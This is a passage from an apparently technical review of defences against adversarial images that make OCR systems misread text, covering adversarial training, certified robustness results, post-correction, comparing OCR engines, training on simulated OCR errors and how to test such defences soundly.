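These results provide little evidence about full pages. The purifier did not work on whole words, so Kumar and colleagues cut each word into characters, purified them one by one and reassembled the word. The method therefore depends on accurate cuts, as the oldest OCR systems did, and a page of 2,000 characters would need about 2,000 cuts.

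The defence's effect on accuracy for unaltered text is also unknown beyond single characters. Kumar and colleagues report about 98% accuracy for unaltered digits and 94% for unaltered letters, with almost no loss from the defence, but they give no figure for unaltered words. They left the Reformer out of the word tests to make the system easier to deploy, so they did not test the complete defence on words.

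### Training the recogniser on adversarial images

In adversarial training, a program attacks each training image using the recogniser's current parameters $\theta$, and the recogniser learns to read the altered image correctly:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), t)\right].$$

Song and Shmatikov point out that it is harder for OCR than for ordinary image classification to assemble adversarial examples that cover every kind of error, because a recogniser can output any string. With Tesseract's 110 characters, there are more than $10^{20}$ possible strings of ten characters.

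The formula avoids part of this problem because its attack only makes the true text less likely, which requires no list of wrong texts. But each attack produces only one misreading. A recogniser trained not to read "not" as "nqt" may still read it as "now".

Song and Shmatikov also note that researchers often assume two nearly identical images belong to the same class, which may not hold for text. Suppose a decimal point consists of four black pixels. On Tesseract's scale from −1 to 1, erasing it changes the image by an L2 distance of 4, only slightly more than the average of about 3 in the antonym attacks. A recogniser that ignored every change of that size would also ignore some decimal points.

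In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) ran the most rigorous test of adversarially trained text recognisers by trying to prove that no attack within a set limit could succeed. They used PGD to train three small recognisers for words in photographs. For each test word, their program calculated the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could take if no pixel changed by more than the limit. For the CTC recogniser, it then listed the symbols that could score highest at each position and checked whether every combination collapsed to the same text. A successful proof covers all attacks within the limit, including adaptive ones.

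The table shows the percentage of words with a successful proof, averaged over six collections. The researchers used the first 200 words that the recogniser had read correctly in each collection.

| Maximum change per pixel | CTC | Step by step with attention | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.8 | 90.7 | 96.9 |
| 0.003 | 72.7 | 59.8 | 71.2 |
| 0.005 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 55.4 |
| 0.01 | – | – | 25.8 |

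The guarantees cover only very small changes. Even a limit of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, is less than a third of the 8/255 that Sun and colleagues allowed. The calculation overestimates how much each unit can vary, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. The overestimate grows quickly in LSTM layers, and for the two recognisers that use them, the share of successful proofs fell sharply for words longer than nine characters.

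Shao and colleagues also found that stronger attacks during training made more words provable but lowered accuracy on clean images. For the CTC and attention recognisers, accuracy began to drop markedly when the training attacks could change pixels by more than 0.05, while the share of provable words hardly rose. The best balance for the vision transformer was at about 0.025.

Proving robustness for a single word took an average of 14 seconds for the vision transformer, 49 for the CTC recogniser and 92 for the attention recogniser. At 14 seconds per word, a 500-word page would take nearly two hours. These recognisers had 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, compared with 34.5 million in the largest version of PP-OCRv6.

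An attacker who knows about adversarial training can use a kind of image change that the training did not include. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (2021) tests this with the distorted text that websites use to block automated visitors. An adversarially trained network reached 96.2% accuracy in training but read 4.0% of the new images, which combined adversarial noise with artificial foreground patterns and channel shifts.

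Protecting the recogniser is also not enough if the attacker can mislead the step that finds text on the page, as Han and colleagues did with MinerU2.5. *BusiNet* (2022) describes a text detector for business documents whose developers trained it on adversarial images, but to help it cope with unfamiliar noise rather than to stop an attacker.

### Correcting and checking the text

Post-correction, the automatic repair of OCR output, works best on non-words. The program by Mei and colleagues accepts a word if it is common enough for its length and if at least one five-word sequence containing it is common in a large collection of web text. For any other word, it lists dictionary words a few character edits away and ranks them by similarity, frequency and fit with the surrounding words.

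On the book about British birds, the program's first suggestion was right for 61.5% of the errors, and one of its first three was right for 71.5%. The highest possible score was 78%, presumably because the right word was not among the candidates for the other 22%.

This design can repair "whicli" but would probably accept "decrease" in the altered NATO email. "Decrease" is a common word, and "to substantially decrease the numbers" is ordinary English, so nothing would trigger a search for a replacement. A plausible but wrong date or amount would pass for the same reason.

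Correction can also damage text that was right. A rare surname may fail the frequency test, and the ranking may then replace it with a more common word. Language models pose a similar risk, as seen when vision-language models silently rewrite text.

A correction can even make an error harder to find. Rakshit and colleagues used language models to repair OCR output, including the printed quotation with missing spaces. Near the end of the quotation, OCR had turned what was evidently "the line if our nation is to survive" into "THEL IFOUR NATIONISTO SURVIV". The correction changed this to "THE L I FOR NATION IS TO SURVIVE". It restored most of the spaces, but it replaced "IFOUR", an obvious error that still contained both original words, with "I FOR", two words found in any dictionary.

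An attacker who knows about the corrector can target a valid word that it will not change, or a non-word that it will turn into the desired word. The second option may require a smaller change to the image.

Another approach is to flag suspicious passages for a person to check. Song and Shmatikov wrote in 2018 that they knew of no automatic system that could tell whether OCR output "makes sense". They expected any such system to raise false alarms and be open to attack itself. Current language models can compare statements across a passage, and one might well detect the contradictions in the altered NATO email.

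No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how often a current language model detects text changed by an adversarial image, or how often it flags ordinary OCR output by mistake. False alarms matter because attacks are probably rare. Suppose an organisation processes a million pages, of which 100 are adversarial, and a check catches 90% of these but flags 1% of the rest. The check would flag 90 adversarial pages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

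An attacker can also run the same kind of language check beforehand, as Song and Shmatikov suggested, and discard any replacement that fails. Language checks also can't be used to determine which of two plausible amounts was on the page. For an invoice, comparing the amount with the original purchase order would be more useful, because altering the invoice image doesn't change the order.

### Comparing different OCR engines

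A targeted attack on one OCR engine often fails to produce the same text on another, so disagreement between two engines can be a sign of an attack. Comparing their outputs can reveal a false but plausible date or amount, which a dictionary check can't detect.

Chen and Xu did not test this defence, but their transfer results allow a rough estimate. If every image that made Tesseract output the target text also made the original recogniser output it, the two would have agreed on the false text in 21% of the successful attacks (19.6 out of 92.4) when the attack could change every pixel. The highest figure for any version of their attack is 37%, so comparing the outputs would have exposed at least 63% of the successful attacks.

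Comparing engines also produces false alarms, because engines disagree even on pages nobody has attacked. If two engines each misread 1% of words independently, they will differ on about 2%, or ten words on a page of 500. Comparing only important words leaves less to review, but with ten such words per invoice, about 18% of invoices would still contain a disagreement.

Many systems use several OCR engines to improve accuracy, not to detect attacks. Mei and colleagues describe earlier research in which adding engines reduced the overall error rate, regardless of how good each added engine was. However, a program that chooses between the engines' outputs can't recover a word that all of them misread, and it may choose the attacker's version when they disagree. Sending disagreements to a person is safer than letting the program choose.

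An attacker who knows both engines can optimise one image against both by minimising the sum of their losses. This is harder than fooling one engine, but the attack on cheque software succeeded at a similar task for about one cheque in six. Han and colleagues' watermarks transferred much better between two sizes of InternVL than between InternVL and Qwen, so two versions of the same model are a poor check on each other.

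### Preparing language software for OCR errors

Researchers can also reduce the damage after recognition by training software on text with OCR errors. This requires many examples of damaged text, each paired with the correct version. Gupte, Romanov and colleagues built a tool called Genalog to produce these pairs (*Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents*, 2021).

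Genalog lays out plain text as a page, damages the image with effects such as blur, specks and ink showing through from the other side, and runs a commercial OCR service on it. It then aligns the output with the original, character by character, and copies over the labels that mark names. The researchers ran it on two standard datasets with labelled names, CoNLL-2003 and CoNLL-2012. With light damage, the CoNLL-2012 pages had a word error rate of 7.5%, close to the 7.3% in a large set of real scans. Heavy damage raised the rate to 33.4%.

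The researchers used these pairs to train a network that restores the text by predicting edits. For each character of the OCR output, the network either keeps, deletes or replaces it, inserts a character before it, or inserts a space and a character. To turn "Cute at" into "Cute cat", it inserts a "c" before the "a". The network always stays aligned with its input, whereas a model that rewrites the whole sentence can lose that alignment after several insertions or deletions. It can make only one edit per character, but most OCR errors in their data were single characters some distance apart.

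Gupte and colleagues then ran the restored text through an entity recogniser that they had trained on clean text and did not change. The table shows the recogniser's F1 score, in per cent, with all types of damage combined.

| Text | CoNLL-2012, light damage | CoNLL-2003, light damage | CNN articles, light damage | CoNLL-2012, heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2 | 86.0 | 98.9 | 83.2 |
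| OCR output | 78.3 | 82.0 | 59.0 | 51.7 |
| Restored | 81.9 | 84.1 | 89.5 | 57.6 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 73% | 52% | 76% | 19% |

Restoration recovered most of the loss when the damage was light but much less when it was heavy. On the heavily damaged CoNLL-2012 pages, the share of correct words rose only from 66.1% to 73.2%.

The result for the CNN news articles is useful because the restoration model was not trained on them, but the scores are not comparable with the others. Nobody had labelled the names in these articles, so the researchers treated the entity recogniser's output on the clean text as correct. Any change from that output counted as an error, even where the original output was wrong.

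Genalog addresses accidental damage, and the study doesn't test attacks. The restoration model learns which errors OCR usually makes, so it may turn "cky" back into "city", but it probably won't correct "Jerry" to "Terry", because "Jerry" is also a plausible name.

Another option is to train the downstream model itself on noisy text, as Jiang and colleagues did with their relation classifier. Xu et al. (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, argue that training on simulated OCR errors suits this purpose better than ordinary adversarial training, which targets a model's weak spots without considering which errors OCR commonly makes. However, a model trained on common errors may still have weak spots that an attacker can find.

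Some training methods defend against words chosen by an attacker. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes classifiers trained so that their robustness to every permitted replacement of words in a text can be proved. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered IMDB film reviews from 89% to 81%, and on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 83% to 79%.

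Such a guarantee works only if the permitted replacements leave the right answer unchanged. In the invented film review, OCR changed two characters and turned "fun" into "junk". A classifier that had to ignore all two-character changes would treat these words alike and could no longer use either to judge a review. Training a program on more text would not enable it to determine which word was on the page.

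### What a sound test needs

A test should include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested, and should count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. The three adaptive attacks on TopoReformer succeed 42% of the time on average for digits, but an attacker who tries all three will succeed at least 81% of the time. Testers should also try different optimisers and more steps, since Wang and colleagues found that a vision-language model seemed resistant until they changed the optimiser.

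The test also needs whole pages, processed with the layout analysis, resizing and compression that the system normally uses. A defence that works on single characters may fail when letters touch, and one that protects the recogniser may leave layout analysis exposed. The number of pages matters too, because even if none of 100 attacked pages fools the system, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

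Researchers should also test the defence on unaltered pages, including faint and crooked scans, and report the added errors, false alarms and processing time, because a system that rejected every page would stop all targeted attacks but be useless. Testing with random noise of the same strength as the attack also helps to distinguish resistance to attacks from a general tolerance of poor images.

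A test of a defence should also measure the harm in the task that uses the text. For invoices, the measure could be how many payments are wrong and how many invoices a person has to check. For an archive, it could be the share of relevant pages that a search finds. A defence may do well in one task and badly in the other. Replacing a false amount on an invoice with an unreadable one prevents a wrong payment, but if a defence replaces a false name in an archive with an unreadable one, a search for the correct name still misses the page.
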